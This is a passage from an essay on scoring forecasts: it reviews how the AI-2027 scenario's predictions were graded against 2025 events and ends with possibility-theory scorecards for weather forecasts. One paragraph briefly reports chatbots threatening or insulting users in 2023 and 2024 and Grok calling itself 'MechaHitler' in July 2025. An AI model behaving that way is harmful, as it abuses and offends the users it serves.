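The overall pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions, 7 of them about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% of the predicted pace and the median is 84%. They preferred to average within categories first, so that computing power counted once, which gave 58 to 66%. This is sensible because they were mainly unsure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power. They also chose the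 method that made their story look less accurate. But if they had published an averaging rule with the story, they would not have had to choose one afterwards.

The choice affects the forecast they drew from the grading. They calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation with 84% gives roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved their own dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

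Mistakes in the story's starting point also distorted the measurements. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 66% of the pace shown in a graph the writers had shared, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 104% of the pace in a central path from the model behind the graph.

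The scenario's writers later thought they had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. By the end of the year, they estimated, the speedup had only reached the level they had first assumed for the beginning. This counted as slow progress, though AI's contribution had grown substantially during the year. The AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, told a reader that this prediction had arguably been graded too harshly.

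Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the story's descriptive claims on schedule, but these claims were much harder to grade. The story had coding systems taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They did not see especially heavy use of such programs for this, but judged the spirit of the prediction correct because the systems were working more independently. The story also described a company training its model to follow a written set of rules. They conceded that this was an easy prediction, since it was already happening when the story came out.

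Another claim was that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users without much prompting. A footnote in the story excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had only partly provoked this, so the footnote did not settle whether the incident counted against the claim. A reader raised a similar problem with the claim that companies would update their models "frequently". The grading counted it as correct, but the reader had taken it to mean daily or weekly training.

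Outsiders judged the same numbers differently. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an October forum post, concluded that the predictions for August had come true about a month late ("weeks, not months"). It credited Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on the bug-fixing test, close to the predicted 85%. Commenters objected that this score came from letting the system make many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. The scenario did not specify whether a score obtained this way would count.

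The post had the same problem with OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, on which the story predicted a score of 65%. The test's developers had since replaced it with a corrected version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on the new version in September, and another system scored 70% in October. One older model had scored 8 points higher on the new version than on the old, and another had scored 7 points lower, so nobody could reliably convert scores between the two. To pass Howard's clairvoyance test, a question would have had to specify which version counted, how many attempts were allowed, and what to do if the test changed.

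Commenters also pointed out that a month's delay is large for a prediction made four or five months ahead, because it means progress was 20 to 25% slower than predicted. One commenter, who doubted that AI would soon automate its own research, wrote that their expectations would not differ much from the scenario's until the start of 2027. Events in 2025 therefore gave little reason to prefer either view. The World3 runs had the same weakness, because the best-fitting ones stayed close together until about 2020 and then diverged.

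Even a forecaster with excellent judgement might expect reality to fall behind such a story, because its writers built it one period at a time, partly by choosing what seemed most likely to come next. Suppose a story has ten steps, each of which will most probably take two months but takes three on average, because a step can run far over but can't take less than zero time. The story lasts 20 months, while reality will typically need about 30, or move at about 67% of the story's pace. One commenter compared this to a picture in which each dot has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely picture is entirely black, but almost every possible picture is about half white. One of the writers replied that their most likely year referred only to when a superhuman coder would arrive, and that they had mixed several approaches when choosing events.

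A pace of 65% therefore doesn't show whether the forecast succeeded. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have made it possible to score the forecast by assigning probabilities to the pace itself. For example, they might have given a 25% chance that events would move at 90% or more of the scenario's pace, a 50% chance of between 50% and 90%, and a 25% chance of less than 50%. All the averages from 58% to 84% would then have fallen in the middle range, so the choice of average would not have affected the score.

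The writers have since published dates that will be easier to score. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, after both had moved their dates later during 2025. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the group had since moved its dates slightly earlier again and was somewhat more confident in them. The story itself becomes easier to test at the end of 2026, when its leading company has $55 billion in annual revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation.

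Other detailed AI forecasts can also be compared with what happened. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the forecasts in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. It does not count growing AI revenue as a success, because the essay had sketched about $100 billion a year and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. It leaves open the claim that AI will do the work of a researcher by 2027, and it marks the later claims about superintelligence as pending. Readers will therefore be able to grade the essay's least important claims some time before the ones that made it famous.

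### Rating outcomes as more or less possible

Planners who reject probabilities might accept a weaker kind of number. In possibility theory, which grew out of Lotfi Zadeh's work in the 1970s, a forecaster rates each outcome from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely plausible), and the ratings don't have to add up to one. Lawson (2026), who works on weather forecasting, proposes a way to score such ratings in *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps*. Lawson compares a coin that has landed heads in half of a hundred tosses with a match between two obscure teams that have never met. A forecaster might say 50% for both, but could rate heads and tails at 1 each and a win for either team at only 0.5, to show how little they know about the match.

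In one of Lawson's worked examples, a forecaster has to forecast the risk of severe storms, which American forecasters rate on a scale of six categories. The forecaster sees conflicting signs and hedges, and the day turns out to be in the "enhanced" category.

| | None | Marginal | Slight | Enhanced | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
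| Rating divided by the highest | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |

The scorecard has five numbers, and all but the first use the bottom row:

- *Ignorance* is 1 minus the highest rating, here 0.45.
- *Depth of truth* is the figure for the category that occurred, here 1.
- *Diffuseness* is the average of the six figures, here 0.44.
- *Support margin* is depth of truth minus diffuseness, here 0.56.
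- *Conditional necessity* is 1 minus the highest figure among the other categories, here 0.27.

The forecaster narrowly favoured the right category and admitted to knowing little. In another of Lawson's cases, a forecaster rates "none" at 0.85 and "moderate" at 0, and a moderate day follows. The support margin is −0.20 and the ignorance only 0.15, so the scorecard distinguishes this confident but wrong forecaster from the cautious one.

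The support margin is useful for scenarios because a forecast earns no credit for calling everything possible. If planners rate every outcome at 1, depth of truth and diffuseness are both 1 whatever happens, and the margin is 0. If they rate three of the four growth bands at 1 and the other at 0, and growth lands in one of the three, the margin is 0.25. Selten's measure gives the same result, because the support margin reduces to it when every rating is 0 or 1. Planners can therefore be scored even if they say only which outcomes are plausible and which are not.

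But the support margin is not a proper scoring rule. With six outcomes, each outcome adds to the expected margin its figure in the bottom row multiplied by its probability minus one sixth. A forecaster who wants the highest expected margin should therefore rate every outcome that is more than one-sixth likely at 1 and every less likely outcome at 0. Someone who thinks one outcome is 60% likely and another 20% would rate both at 1. Lawson leaves open whether the five numbers together encourage honesty, and argues that raising one of them usually makes another worse.

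Lawson also converts the ratings into probabilities so that forecasters can use the log score. In the hedged case, he sets aside 0.45 as "unsure" and divides the other 0.55 among the categories in proportion to their ratings. The "enhanced" category gets 0.21. In Lawson's figures, 6% of days are "enhanced", so the outcome was about 3.5 times as probable under the forecast as under that base rate.

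This conversion penalises forecasters for admitting ignorance, which possibility theory is meant to let them do. Nothing that happens can count as "unsure", so the probability given to that category is always wasted. If the same forecaster had claimed no ignorance and raised every rating in proportion, the "enhanced" category would have had a probability of 0.38, and the outcome would have favoured the forecast by 6.3 to one. Every other category with a rating above 0 would have gained by the same factor, so a forecaster who cares about the log score should never admit ignorance. Lawson intends ignorance to count against a forecast, and keeps it as a separate number that readers can see.

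Possibility ratings, like probabilities, need a complete list of outcomes, and Lawson says forecasts with an open list are an unsolved problem. Shell's objection to probabilities therefore applies to these ratings too. Readers also can't work out from published scenarios how possible the writers thought each outcome was, so planners would have to supply the ratings themselves. Lawson tested the scorecard on 800 simulated days, so it is still unknown whether real forecasters admit more ignorance about days that are harder to forecast.
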